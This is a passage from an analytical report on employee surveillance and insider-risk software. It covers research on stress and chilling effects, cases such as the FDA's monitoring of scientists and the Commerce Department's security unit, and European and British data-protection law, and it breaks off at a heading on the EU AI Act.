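The researchers estimate that the true correlation also varies widely between studies, with a standard deviation of 0.16. If it follows a bell curve around the average of 0.09, monitoring is associated with less misconduct in more than a quarter of settings. Successes such as the theft-detection program in American restaurants are therefore compatible with the average. These figures don't measure the theft of trade secrets, which is far too rare to affect an average based largely on slacking and minor rule-breaking.

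### What makes monitoring easier to accept

Many studies compare different kinds of monitoring instead of comparing monitored with unmonitored staff. Ravid and colleagues pooled these studies separately. They call monitoring more invasive when it covers more of what people do, singles out individuals or gives people less control over it.

| Feature of the monitoring | Attitudes to work | Performance | Stress |
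|---|---:|---:|---:|
| More transparent | 0.24 (0.10 to 0.39) | 0.10 (−0.06 to 0.25) | Only two studies |
| More invasive | −0.17 (−0.25 to −0.08) | −0.22 (−0.42 to −0.01) | 0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
| More control for the employee | 0.24 (0.12 to 0.36) | 0.06 (−0.55 to 0.69) | No figure |

Employees who know what their employer collects tend to be more satisfied and committed, and to consider their employer fairer and more supportive. These differences are larger than any in the first table. The results don't show that openness improves performance, and its effect on stress is unclear.

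Ravid and colleagues conclude that people find monitoring stressful "regardless of monitoring characteristics", but their data don't support so broad a claim. They could compare effects on stress only by the monitoring's purpose, by whether it watched the task or the person, and by whether it collected data continuously. They found no clear differences, but no study of monitoring for staff development had measured stress, and two studies were too few to test transparency. Kalischko and Riedl list five studies in which fully announcing the monitoring weakened its effect on stress, so openness may help with stress too.

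The employer's stated reason also seems to matter. Attitudes were worse under monitoring meant for appraisal, loss prevention or profit (−0.20) and marginally better under monitoring for administration or safety (0.05), though the second figure comes from only three samples. The average was most negative (−0.27) when the employer gave no reason, but the interval ran from −0.59 to 0.05.

A good reason for monitoring does not always prevent its negative effects. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* describes research by Holt, Lang and Sutton in which job candidates considered a heavily monitored company less ethical, and the usual justifications did not change their minds. In the German survey by Siegel and colleagues, neither the purpose workers perceived nor consultation by managers reliably weakened the link between monitoring and stress. The link between monitoring and satisfaction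 was more negative at firms whose staff thought monitoring helped them develop, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The survey covered only 29 firms, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The survey also found no sign that an influential works council weakened the effects of monitoring. The researchers report that firms with more influential councils had more monitoring, but their estimate is 1.05, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.33. Their statistical model often produces ratios, in which 1 means no difference, and if the estimate is a ratio, it shows no relationship. Otherwise, one extra point of influence on a five-point scale would nearly triple the number of monitoring practices, which is hard to believe.

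### Why silence is hard to measure

Nobody can count a chilling effect directly, because it consists of things people did not say or do. If an employer receives fewer complaints after installing monitoring, it may have fewer problems, or its staff may be more afraid to complain.

A chilling effect is even harder to detect when a company receives few reports. Suppose a company receives ten reports of wrongdoing in an average year, and monitoring scares off four of the ten people who would have reported, leaving six reports. Even without monitoring, chance would produce six or fewer reports in about one year in eight, so a manager who saw the drop would have little reason to suspect a chilling effect.

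Researchers can ask employees whether they hold back, but the most frightened may not answer honestly, especially on a company computer. Asking whether they would speak up in a hypothetical situation avoids part of this problem, although their answers may differ from what they actually do.

The evidence from workplaces is thin and mostly indirect. In a survey of 100 employees at German publishers and travel firms, those who were keener to learn told managers more often what they thought about the company, their department and their own job. Employees at firms undergoing rapid digital change were keener to learn, but only if they hardly felt watched. This suggests surveillance might make staff less curious and so lead them to make fewer suggestions to managers. However, employees answered all the questions at one time, only one question measured how watched they felt, and none covered reporting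 misconduct.

*Monitoring what and how* (2015) links monitoring that was unpredictable and focused on individuals to less organisational citizenship behaviour, which is voluntary help beyond a person's duties. Speaking up about a problem is often help of this kind. The factory workers whom Bernstein's students joined in China hid even useful shortcuts from managers. Hiding a shortcut differs from withholding a complaint, but both deprive managers of information.

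Direct measurements of how monitoring affects whistleblowing and union organising seem to be scarcer still, but there are good reasons to expect an effect. Forcepoint's whistleblowing model checked for contact with media organisations, and an employee who knew that would have a reason not to email a journalist, even lawfully. Organising is also vulnerable because it depends on a series of conversations. If a campaign needs five people in turn to approach a colleague, and monitoring makes each 20% less likely to do so, the chance that all five conversations happen falls by about two-thirds. A survey that found only slight reluctance in each person could therefore miss a large effect on organising.

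### Evidence from state surveillance

The better-known experiments concern government surveillance. The communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 people an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes against the Islamic State group, according to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*. She reminded about half of them that the National Security Agency (NSA) can collect data on what people do online, then asked how willing they would be to express an opinion publicly.

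Quartz's *Research finds that government surveillance has a chilling effect on online discourse* reports a strong effect among the roughly two-thirds of participants who considered the surveillance justified. In this group, people who believed most Americans agreed with them were more willing to speak, while those who thought they were in the minority were less willing. Accepting surveillance therefore did not prevent people from staying silent, and staff who approve of their employer's security software may likewise not feel free to disagree with their employer.

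The result may not apply to the workplace, because participants only said what they would do, and the subject was a war rather than a safety fault or a manager's expenses. The effect could be stronger at work, because an employer can refuse a promotion or dismiss someone, whereas the NSA was unlikely to punish anybody for a comment on airstrikes. It could be weaker, because employees can often talk in person instead of writing to each other.

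### How many people work under monitoring

Recent surveys give very different figures, partly because they ask different questions. Richard van Hooijdonk, a blogger on technology trends, cites a 2025 survey by ExpressVPN in which 74% of US employers used online tools to track work. Web browsing logs (62%) and real-time screen tracking (59%) were the most common. According to Okoone's *Employee monitoring has reached record levels*, ExpressVPN questioned 1,500 employers and 1,500 employees, and 24% of the employees said they took fewer breaks to avoid looking idle. ExpressVPN sells software that hides internet traffic, so it benefits when people worry about surveillance.

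Surveys of workers produce lower numbers. ITPro's *Workplace monitoring is still out of control* cites research by Software Finder, a firm that advises businesses on software, which found that one worker in five was monitored by an activity tracker. Isarta's *Workplace surveillance* reports that about a third of employees feel monitored, and that managers feel it more than other staff. All three figures could be correct, because an employer that logs only one department's browsing still counts among the 74%, even though most of its staff may have no tracker and some may not know about the logs.

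Siegel and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the latest representative survey dated from 2007, when about half of the US companies surveyed monitored staff electronically. Without newer representative surveys, claims that monitoring is at record levels are hard to check. None of the recent figures shows how many employers run insider risk software, and employers can use the same browsing logs to measure productivity or to look for thieves.

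The surveys also suggest that monitored workers trust their employers less. ITPro reports that in Software Finder's research, tracked staff were 73% more likely to distrust their employer and twice as likely to be looking for another job. The 73% is a relative increase, so it could mean about 35% against 20% or 3.5% against 2%. In the survey that Isarta describes, employees who felt monitored were three times as likely to be stressed every day. As with the workplace studies in the meta-analyses, a bad employer could cause both the monitoring and the distrust. Employees who are about to leave may also notice surveillance more.

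### From measuring work to looking for thieves

Staff may react less or more strongly to insider risk monitoring than to performance monitoring, partly because they may not know about it. A call-centre worker may see her own call times all day, but Ines may never learn that software scored her downloads, and a system she does not know about cannot make her anxious. If she finds out later, perhaps when an investigator asks about 340 drawings, her employer will not have been open with her about the monitoring, and such openness is associated with better attitudes.

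The suspicion is also more serious, since a suspected thief risks dismissal and prosecution, while a slow worker risks a poor review. Ravid and colleagues group loss prevention with appraisal, where attitudes were reliably worse. They group monitoring that protects the organisation from harm with administration and safety, where attitudes were not reliably worse. Insider risk monitoring fits both categories, and staff may well see it as a search for thieves, although their employer will naturally call it protection.

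Ravid and colleagues found few studies of monitoring aimed at thoughts, feelings or physiology, which they consider among the most invasive kinds. Some insider risk products do this kind of monitoring, for example by searching emails for anger. Insider risk monitoring also scores individuals, usually without telling them what raises the score. This resembles the individual, unpredictable monitoring that *Monitoring what and how* links to worse attitudes.

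The participants in the studies that Siegel and colleagues pooled also differ from engineers and administrators with access to trade secrets. Their average age was about 29, and many were students or clerical workers. Half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier. Engineers and administrators may accept security checks as part of the job, as many bank staff do, or they may resent them more because they are used to being trusted.

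Measuring average stress can also miss the people whom insider risk monitoring harms most. Suppose a company with 1,000 staff wrongly questions 40 of them in a year, which raises their stress by one standard deviation and leaves everyone else's unchanged. Average stress then rises by only 0.04 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, researchers would need about 9,800 people at monitored companies and as many at unmonitored ones. They would learn more by interviewing the people whom employers had wrongly suspected, although few employers would want to name them.

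The finding on openness probably applies best to insider-threat monitoring, because it concerns how people respond to being told what their employer does. The average effects on stress and misconduct are weaker guides. A company that wanted reliable figures would have to measure both among its own staff before and after installing the software.

### Support as a security measure

Some insider threat specialists think employers should reduce the number of people who want to harm them, as well as detect those who try. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which also produced the CERT data, made this case in *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016). Its researchers call monitoring, restrictions and punishment negative incentives, and warn that relying on them too heavily can make the threat worse. Positive incentives give staff reasons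 to act in the organisation's interest.

The researchers considered three conditions that employers can influence: how engaged people are in their jobs, how connected they feel to colleagues, and how much they believe their employer values their work and cares about their wellbeing (perceived organisational support). They regard support as the foundation. It includes fair pay decisions, help with personal difficulties and a trustworthy way to raise a grievance.

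Siegel and colleagues suggest that employees who take monitoring as a sign of distrust may mistreat their employer to get even. If so, employees may also respond to support with loyalty. A supported employee who has just lost a promotion might complain to a manager instead of deleting files.

The exploratory Carnegie Mellon research examined past incidents, surveyed organisations, and linked greater support to less insider misconduct. This link cannot show that support prevented misconduct, because an organisation may become stricter after an attack, and staff who plan to leave may already feel unsupported. A convincing test would introduce better grievance procedures at some sites before others and compare the number of incidents.

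Ravid and colleagues found no clear relationship between being monitored and feeling supported (interval −0.32 to 0.76). Monitored workers tended to feel more supported when the monitoring was more transparent (0.37, interval 0.07 to 0.66). An employer could therefore keep some security monitoring and still try to treat staff fairly.

Supporting staff should help most with disgruntled employees, less with people who steal mainly for money, and not at all with an outsider who uses a stolen password. If support reduced the number of threats, the monitoring software would look less accurate even though fewer people were trying to harm the company. Suppose better treatment of staff halved the number of real threats from 10 to 5 among 10,000 employees. With the same 80% recall and 1% false positive rate as before, precision would fall from about 7% to 4%.

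## Documented cases of misuse, mistaken suspicion and missed insiders

A few documented cases show what happened to particular people whom an employer watched, wrongly suspected or failed to stop, whereas surveys and experiments measure average effects on large groups. The most detailed cases come from the US government, because Congress and inspectors general can demand its records. Most of these predate today's AI tools.

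| Case | How the employer looked for suspects | AI involved? |
|---|---|---|
| US Food and Drug Administration, 2010–2011 | Screenshots, copies of drives, a short list of search terms | No |
| US Department of Commerce, until 2021 | Keyword searches of email, names run through databases | None described |
| Amazon, 2020 | An advertised job for an analyst | Unknown |
| US Environmental Protection Agency, 2025 | Alleged scanning of staff messages | Alleged, not confirmed |
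| OpenAI, 2026 | A chatbot with access to staff messages and documents | Yes, according to one unnamed source |
| Massachusetts Air National Guard, 2023 | Colleagues noticed odd behaviour | No |

### Scientists who complained about medical devices

By January 2009, a group of scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had written to President-elect Obama's transition team to say that managers were corrupting the review of medical devices. According to *Statement of Senator Charles E. Grassley* (2014), they also took their concerns to Congress and the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that handles whistleblowers' complaints.

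Newspapers then began to quote the agency's internal documents. In March 2010, the New York Times quoted one of the scientists and described a confidential application from GE Healthcare, whose lawyers complained to the FDA. Managers already had some evidence against this scientist, because a check of access records after an earlier leak had found that only this scientist had opened the leaked files without a valid reason.

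*Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Computer Monitoring of Certain Employees* (2014), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS), which includes the FDA, describes what happened next. GE's letter reached the director of the device centre on 21 April. The next day, a contractor remotely installed Spector on the scientist's laptop. The program took a screenshot every few seconds and logged every keystroke, including passwords, though the inspector general found no evidence that anyone had read the keystroke logs. A second program, EnCase, copied the contents of his drives and of a private memory stick he had plugged in.

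A manager supplied a single page of search terms: "colonography", the number format of device applications, and the names of colleagues whose reports the scientist might have ghostwritten. Contractors then looked through the screenshots by eye and passed the suspicious ones to a manager who knew the devices. At one screenshot every ten seconds, an eight-hour day produces 2,880 images, so the contractors had 28,800 to read for every two working weeks.

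Spector could not be limited to relevant material, so it recorded everything on the screen, including emails to members of Congress. The inspector general found no evidence that the FDA had set out to capture these emails. But the contractor's interim report listed a member of Congress and congressional staff as "ancillary" subjects, because the scientists had written to them about the matters under investigation.

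The FDA extended the monitoring to four more scientists, partly because of their email contact with the first. The first scientist's appointment expired within four months after monitoring began, while he was on administrative leave. The FDA did not renew a second scientist's appointment, and the Commissioned Corps, a uniformed health service, dismissed a third. A fourth received notice of removal but returned on a temporary appointment in 2012. The fifth still worked at the FDA in 2014. Prosecutors reviewed the evidence and brought no charges.

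The inspector general considered it reasonable for the FDA to suspect the scientists of leaking, and in 2011 the agency apologised to several companies because an employee had emailed out their confidential information. But the employee sent those emails in July or August 2010, months after the leak that had started the monitoring. The centre's director also told a colleague that, as he understood it, staff could give confidential information to the press if they thought the FDA was ignoring an urgent danger to public health.

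The inspector general mainly criticized the FDA for having no policy on such monitoring and taking no legal advice before it started. There was also no sign that managers had considered any other method. This criticism is more credible because the review accepted the FDA's reasons for concern. However, the inspector general was not a complete outsider, since the FDA had asked the same office to investigate the leaks in 2010.

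The House Oversight Committee's *Issa, Grassley Report on FDA Employee Monitoring* (2014) calls the FDA's monitoring programme "highly-invasive". Democrats defended the programme at a hearing by citing the inspector general's findings, according to AP's *Republicans blast FDA monitoring of whistleblowers* (2014).

Staff of the House Oversight Committee also asked why the FDA had investigated a past leak by recording new messages. The contractor answered that old messages sent through private webmail leave hardly any trace on a computer. The monitoring was therefore better suited to catching the scientists in a new offence than to finding the source of the earlier leak.

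Six current and former FDA scientists sued over the agency's monitoring, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the case in *Hardy v. Hamburg* (2014). The judge called the allegations "troubling" but dismissed the case on purely procedural grounds, according to Faegre Drinker's *Judge Dismisses FDA Spying Case But Not Because It's Innocent*. The ruling did not settle whether the monitoring was lawful.

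### Searching staff email for Chinese phrases

The US Department of Commerce created a small security unit, the Investigations and Threat Management Service, in 2006 to centralise investigations. In 2014, the department added detecting insider threats to the unit's duties. In 2021, minority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee published a report on the unit based on more than 100 interviews and thousands of documents.

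The documents show that the unit searched staff email for Chinese phrases. Some, such as "highly secret", might help to find a spy, but others, such as "funding support" and "state key laboratory", are ordinary terms for any scientist who works with Chinese colleagues. A search in Chinese can also find only people who write or receive Chinese, so every suspect it produces will seem to confirm that such people are the risk.

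Other allegations rest on the accounts of whistleblowers, many of them former members of the unit. They said agents ran ethnic surnames through secure databases without evidence of any threat. One said the unit opened a case on any researcher who received an email from a Chinese university inviting them to apply for a talent programme.

A former agent wrote that the unit's leaders refused to let agents close inconclusive cases against ethnic Chinese staff. A former senior official described a case against a Chinese-American employee that stayed open for four years, even though agents had read her emails and watched her home without finding a threat. When investigators treat a lack of evidence as a reason to keep looking, an employee has no way to clear her name.

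The unit, whose original job was to protect the department and its secretary, also investigated its critics. John Costello, an official appointed to set up internal controls over the unit, became the subject of a leak investigation after he left the department in early 2021. Three employees associated with him lost access to secure rooms, although the Senate staff found no evidence of a breach. In 2020 the unit also began logging the public's critical comments about the census, many of them from Twitter accounts with fewer than 100 followers.

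In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Report of the Programmatic Review of the Investigations and Threat Management Service* (2021), the department's own lawyers found that the unit had about 1,945 open cases and 11 criminal investigators, or about 177 cases each. They estimated that only 10–15% of the cases had seen any activity since January 2020, and they found only two investigations in the unit's history that led to criminal charges.

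Many of the unit's open cases concerned letters to the secretary, not staff, and only 54 had reached the stage that the unit called an investigation. The cases therefore don't show that almost every employee the unit investigated was innocent, or that the rest were criminals. The Senate staff accepted that many investigations had targeted legitimate threats. The department decided to abolish the unit but keep insider threat detection, moving it to other offices with better oversight.

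In a widely known case, the unit began investigating Sherry Chen, a Chinese-American scientist at the National Weather Service, in 2012. The government accused her of unlawfully downloading sensitive data and portrayed her as a spy, then dropped all charges on the eve of her trial, according to *Sherry Chen v. United States*, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). She also lost her job. In 2022 the government settled her claims for about $1.8 million. The ACLU presents her side, and a settlement is not a court's finding of discrimination. Still, the government would be unlikely to have dropped the charges and then paid so much if it had been confident in its evidence.

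Neither official report describes any use of AI. Keyword searches, databases and a spreadsheet of cases were enough.

### Organisers, critics and leakers

Christl cites a 2020 Amazon advertisement for an analyst to track labour organising. Amazon withdrew it, saying the job description was wrong. The advertisement does not show that anyone searched an organiser's messages.

In April 2025, Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on U.S. federal workers, sources say* reported allegations about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team under Elon Musk that was cutting federal spending and staff. Two people with knowledge of the matter said officials had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that DOGE was using AI to monitor programs such as Microsoft Teams. A third source said they had been told DOGE was looking for hostile language about President Trump or Musk.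 Reuters could not confirm that AI was being used in this way.

The EPA told Reuters that it was considering AI to make the agency more efficient, but was not using it "as it makes personnel decisions in concert with DOGE", as quoted in Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly using AI to monitor government comms*. In that statement, the EPA did not say whether AI was reading messages. The agency had put nearly 600 workers on leave since January, but the reports do not link any of them to a flagged message.

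Disliking the president does not make an official an insider threat. A tool that searched for signs of dislike could also wrongly flag complaints about work as hostility, a risk it would share with Forcepoint's list of negative words.

The managers' warnings to staff are the best-supported part of the story. One manager reportedly told them, "Be careful what you say, what you type and what you do." Staff who believed this had a reason to stop criticising policy in writing, even if DOGE never scanned any messages. A rumour of AI monitoring can therefore be enough to cause a chilling effect.

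The clearest report of a modern language model being used to look for insiders concerns OpenAI. In February 2026 the news site The Information, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI's security team uses a special version of ChatGPT to find leakers (summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*). When a news article about the company's internal affairs appears, the team gives the text to the chatbot, which can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The chatbot then suggests which files or channels contained the published information and who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

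Like any search that starts from a known leak, this one is more likely to identify a leaker correctly than scoring all staff in advance. But having access to the material doesn't show that someone leaked it.

Searching for employees who knew several of the article's facts shortens the list of suspects, but it assumes that one person leaked them all. Suppose the reporter had one source on the hardware team and another on the finance team, and each leaked a fact that only people working with that team knew. The search would miss both leakers and make the few employees who work with both teams the main suspects.

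### A leaker whose colleagues had noticed

Jack Teixeira, a member of the 102nd Intelligence Wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared top-secret information on the chat service Discord, including intelligence on Russia's war in Ukraine. The authorities arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21. He later pleaded guilty and received 15 years in prison.

In a statement quoted by Stars and Stripes (2023), the Air Force said people in Teixeira's unit had noticed him looking for intelligence and failed to take proper action. Its inspector general found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was passing the information on. But WBUR's *Air Force disciplines 15 in connection to Teixeira case* (2023) reports that several officials intentionally failed to take the required action on his suspicious behaviour. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, some of whom lost their commands.

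Better detection would probably not have helped much, since detection was not the step that failed. An insider is stopped only if somebody notices the behaviour, reports it and acts on the report:

chance of stopping the insider = P(noticed) × P(reported, if noticed) × P(acted on, if reported)

With invented values of 90% for noticing a warning sign, 30% for reporting it and 80% for acting on the report, the chance that all three happen is about 22%. Software that noticed every sign would raise this only to 24%, while doubling the chance of reporting would raise it to 43%. An automatic alert could help with reporting, because it doesn't depend on a colleague's willingness to report a friend. Somebody still has to act on the alert, which nobody did in the attack on the retailer Target.

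The warning signs also look clearer in hindsight, because the inquiry started from a known leaker and worked backwards. To judge how strong a sign his behaviour was, investigators would also need to know how many other airmen read intelligence they did not need for their jobs and never leaked any. If there were hundreds, reporting everyone who did this would have flagged Teixeira along with hundreds of airmen who were not leakers.

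Some monitoring catches real offenders. Pink Sheet's *FDA Spyware Suit* mentions that the FDA's computer monitoring had earlier attracted attention in an insider trading case involving one of the agency's chemists. The article treats that case as genuine crime, in contrast to the scientists' claim of retaliation. The chemist's case is well over a decade old and provides no evidence about the accuracy of AI. Together, the two cases show that one agency could use computer monitoring against both a suspected criminal and people who had complained to Congress. Google reports more recent successes for Facade but gives no details of the people it caught.

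The check of access records in the FDA case may be a better model than either. It covered the files that had leaked, involved no screenshots and turned up one name. It could not prove that this person had given the files to a reporter, but it gave managers something specific to ask him about.

### What the cases have in common

Managers' and investigators' assumptions largely decided who came under suspicion. The FDA started with a man quoted in a newspaper, and the Commerce unit chose to search in Chinese. Software then gave the employer far more material about these people than it had on anyone else. With enough material, an investigator can find a broken rule in almost anybody's record, so the violations found afterwards are weak evidence that the choice of whom to investigate was fair.

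Several cases also involve employees who criticised their employer, partly because complaining and leaking can leave similar logs. An engineer who reports a dangerous pump to a regulator and one who sells its design to a competitor may both open old files, copy them and write to somebody outside the company. Even a perfectly accurate detector of this behaviour would flag both. Telling them apart requires judging who received the information and why, and the managers whom the engineer has complained about are poorly suited to do that.

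The surveillance tended to grow. The FDA first monitored one scientist and later five. Monitoring for threats against the commerce secretary spread to strangers' opinions of the census. Each extension had some connection to the one before. The FDA never had to justify the whole programme to anyone outside the agency before continuing.

Outside review came late. The health department's inspector general examined the FDA's monitoring only after the New York Times reported on it in July 2012, more than two years after the monitoring began. The Commerce Department's inspector general had received complaints about that department's unit by 2017, but the unit continued its investigations until 2021.

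Poor records made the reviews harder. The FDA could not produce the written instructions given to the contractor who did the monitoring. Whistleblowers said that any user of the Commerce unit's case spreadsheet could change or delete entries. Modern products that log every search would clearly improve on both, provided someone independent reads the logs.

The time needed for human review kept the older cases small, and AI could remove that limit. If a reviewer spent two seconds on each of the 28,800 screenshots that one employee produces in a fortnight, the review would take 16 hours, and an employer would need about 200 full-time reviewers to watch 1,000 staff. A language model could read the screenshots instead, and the employer would pay only for the computing. The same technology could also protect people better than Spector did if the employer instructed it to, for example by setting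 aside messages to Congress or to a lawyer before anyone reads them.

### Cases that never become public

Published cases are a poor guide to how often misuse, mistaken suspicion and missed insiders occur, because some kinds of event are much more likely to become public than others. The invented figures below describe a year's events at many employers.

| Event | Number | Chance of becoming public | Public cases |
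|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Monitoring catches a real insider | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| Monitoring flags a harmless employee, who is never told | 2,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| An employer seriously misuses monitoring | 10 | 50% | 5 |

Serious misuse makes up only about 0.5% of the events here but more than half of the public cases, while false alarms make up 95% of the events and less than a quarter of the public cases. Someone who read only the news would overestimate the share of serious misuse and still know of only half the cases of it. Nobody knows how likely each kind of event really is to become public, so nobody can calculate a correction for this bias.

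Successful detections often go unpublicised for ordinary reasons. A company that catches an engineer copying designs may prefer to let him resign, since a trial would alarm customers and reveal how it caught him. If an alert leads a manager to speak to an employee before any harm is done, there may be no offence to report. Vendors publicise selected successes.

Employees who never learn that the software flagged them cannot complain, sue or call a journalist. The FDA's contractor could install Spector without the scientists' knowledge. At the Commerce Department, many employees asked whether the security unit had investigated them. The reviewers recommended telling staff about their legal rights to see and correct their records. They also recommended that the department not use the unit's information in future decisions without legal review and independent corroboration. Otherwise, an unproven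 suspicion in an old file could keep someone from being promoted without their knowing why.

The people in the published cases are also unusual. The FDA scientists already had contacts in Congress and the press, which helped make them suspects and probably helped make their treatment a scandal. Chen faced a criminal trial, so she had lawyers and a public record of the accusation. An office worker whose employer quietly decides not to renew her contract has neither. Private companies are probably under-represented too, since no inspector general can demand their files.

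Published cases are also a biased sample of missed insiders. Teixeira shared secrets with a group of people online, so somebody was likely to notice eventually. An employee who sells documents to a single buyer may never be discovered, which means published cases cannot show what share of insiders an employer catches.

The Commerce Department's review comes closest to avoiding these problems, because the reviewers set out to examine every open case, not just those that had led to complaints. Other employers could get similar evidence from a random sample of closed alerts, which, unlike a collection of scandals, would let them estimate how often alerts lead to unjustified action against employees. If an independent reviewer examined 200 closed alerts and found that 20 had led to such action, the true share would probably lie between 7% and 15%.

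## European and British law on monitoring staff

Suppose Ines's employer has sites in Germany and Britain and wants one system for both. The software would give every employee a risk score based on logs of file use, the tone of messages, and personnel records such as resignations and poor reviews. No European or British law forbids such a score outright, but the company could justify using the file logs much more easily than the messages.

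### Reading messages at work

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence, at work as well as at home. It binds states rather than companies, so employees must first sue in their own country. They can then complain to the European Court of Human Rights that the national courts failed to protect them.

Bogdan Bărbulescu worked in sales for a private Romanian company that banned personal use of its computers. At the company's request, he had set up a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers. The company fired him in 2007 after monitoring the account and finding private conversations with his brother and fiancée, according to the American Society of International Law.

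Ten years later, the European Court of Human Rights found by eleven votes to six that Romania had violated Article 8 (*Monitoring of an employee's electronic communications amounted to a breach*, 2017). One reason was that the Romanian courts never established whether the company had warned Bărbulescu that it might monitor his messages (*Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Bărbulescu v. Romania*, 2017). Knowing about the ban on personal use did not mean he knew that his employer might read what he wrote.

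The judgment lists six factors that national courts must weigh.

| Factor | What it means for the risk score |
|---|---|
| Advance notice | Staff should know that software analyses their messages before it starts |
| Extent of the monitoring | Recording who wrote to whom is less intrusive than analysing the wording, and a short check on one person less than permanent scoring of everyone |
| The employer's reasons | Reading messages needs a weightier reason than logging file access |
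| Less intrusive methods | The company should ask whether file logs alone would be enough |
| Consequences for the employee | A score meant to stop theft should not influence pay |
| Safeguards | The company should not open messages unless it has warned staff that it might |

The court can accept secret monitoring in serious cases. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), it accepted ten days of hidden cameras in a supermarket because the manager had found large unexplained losses and reasonably suspected staff of theft. It added that the slightest suspicion would not be enough. Ines's employer could cite this ruling if it secretly checked a few people after a leak. It gives little support for secretly scoring a whole workforce, because the software starts before anyone is suspected.

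Winning such a case brings an employee little. The court awarded Bărbulescu €1,365 in costs and no damages.

### A legal basis for each source

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds more detailed rules, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. Both require an employer to have a legal basis for using personal data. Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, explains the possible legal bases in *Employment practices and data protection* (2023).

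Consent is a weak legal basis for monitoring staff. It counts only if people give it freely, and the ICO considers it usually unsuitable at work because employees are likely to feel that they can't refuse. Relying on consent would also weaken security, since an employee who intended to steal could refuse to be monitored.

Most employers would have to rely on their legitimate interests, which means passing three tests: the employer has a legitimate aim, the monitoring is necessary for that aim, and the employees' interests don't override it. Protecting pump designs is clearly a legitimate aim. File logs probably pass the other two tests, because the company can't find out who copied a drawing without a record of access, and staff expect a file server to keep one.

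Analysing the tone of messages is much harder to defend as necessary. The company would need to show that the analysis finds thieves whom the file logs miss, and vendors publish hardly any evidence of this. The ICO says employers would find it difficult to justify monitoring the content of messages if network traffic data would serve the purpose. In one of its examples, a recruitment agency suspects staff of passing commercial secrets to a competitor. The agency first uses itemised call records to narrow down the suspects, then limits further monitoring to them. A sentiment model is instead run on everybody's messages to identify suspects.

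Messages also contain information that the GDPR protects more strictly, such as details of health, religion and union membership. A bank needs only a legal basis to monitor its workers' transactions for fraud, according to the ICO. If it monitors all email, it needs a further legal condition, because it is likely to capture messages to union representatives or occupational health staff. British employers who monitor workers to detect crime need another specific condition.

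Personnel records are difficult to use because the company collected them for a different purpose. In an example from the ICO, an employer that records network connections to plan office space should not reuse them to judge performance without a new legal basis and a fresh assessment of whether the new use is necessary and proportionate. Adding a poor performance review to a risk score raises the same problem. A resignation date is easier to defend if the company uses it only to check what departing staff copy.

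An employer must write a data protection impact assessment before starting any monitoring that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The ICO requires one for monitoring emails and messages. If the assessment finds a high risk that the employer cannot reduce, the employer must consult the regulator before monitoring begins. The requirement is useful, but the employer writes the assessment itself and does not normally have to publish it. An assessment of insider risk software would be more informative if it included false positive rates and precision, which the ICO's guidance does not specifically require.

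### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to face decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union's SCHUFA judgment (*OQ v Land Hessen*, 2023) weakens an employer's argument that its software makes no decisions because an analyst reviews every alert.

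SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency what data it held. It told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

The court read the word "decision" broadly enough to cover a probability. The score had a significant effect because banks almost always refused a loan when it was low, according to the German court that had referred the case. Calculating the score was therefore itself a decision, even though a bank made the final decision on the loan. Otherwise, the court reasoned, applicants could not get an explanation from anyone. The agency would not owe them one because it had decided nothing, and the bank would not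 know how the agency had calculated the score.

This reasoning would apply to an insider risk score if managers suspended nearly everyone the software flagged. According to the commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023), it is less clear that a credit score is a decision, and the court relied on the description of how lenders behaved. An employee would similarly need evidence of how her employer responds to the scores.

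The share of alerts that analysts confirm would be a good first measure of whether they defer to the software. A high share would not prove that they do, because analysts who judged each case independently would also confirm most alerts from very accurate software. But software is seldom that accurate at detecting rare threats. In the earlier example of 10,000 staff, the software flagged 108 people, of whom 8 were real threats. An analyst who confirmed 95% of those alerts would confirm about 103, at least 95 of them wrongly. That would be strong evidence that the analyst was deferring to the software.

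The SCHUFA case involved separate companies, and the court stressed that there were three parties. In staff monitoring, the employer usually controls both the score and the decision, while the vendor only processes data on its instructions, so the employee knows whom to ask. An employer could rely on this difference, but the better view is that a score counts as a decision if suspension, dismissal or a lost promotion almost always follows from it. Otherwise, an employer could escape Article 22 by having an analyst approve nearly every alert, leaving employees with no more protection than SCHUFA's critics feared for borrowers.

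The case is weaker if a high score leads only to an investigation. Being investigated can be frightening, but an alert that an analyst closes without telling anyone probably doesn't affect the employee significantly. Automatic restrictions are different because no analyst takes part. Blocking one file transfer is surely too minor to count, but locking an employee out of her account for a week might count.

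If the score counts as a decision, Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits it unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the employee's explicit consent. A state could authorise some scoring of this kind, because the GDPR's preamble lists preventing fraud and keeping services secure among the purposes such a law may serve. An employer relying on consent or a contract must let the employee give her side, contest the decision and have a person intervene.

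Ines could also demand meaningful information about the logic behind the score. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court held that this means an intelligible explanation of how the company used the person's data. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. Ines might then learn that 340 downloads and a poor review had raised her score.

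### Emotions and the EU's AI Act

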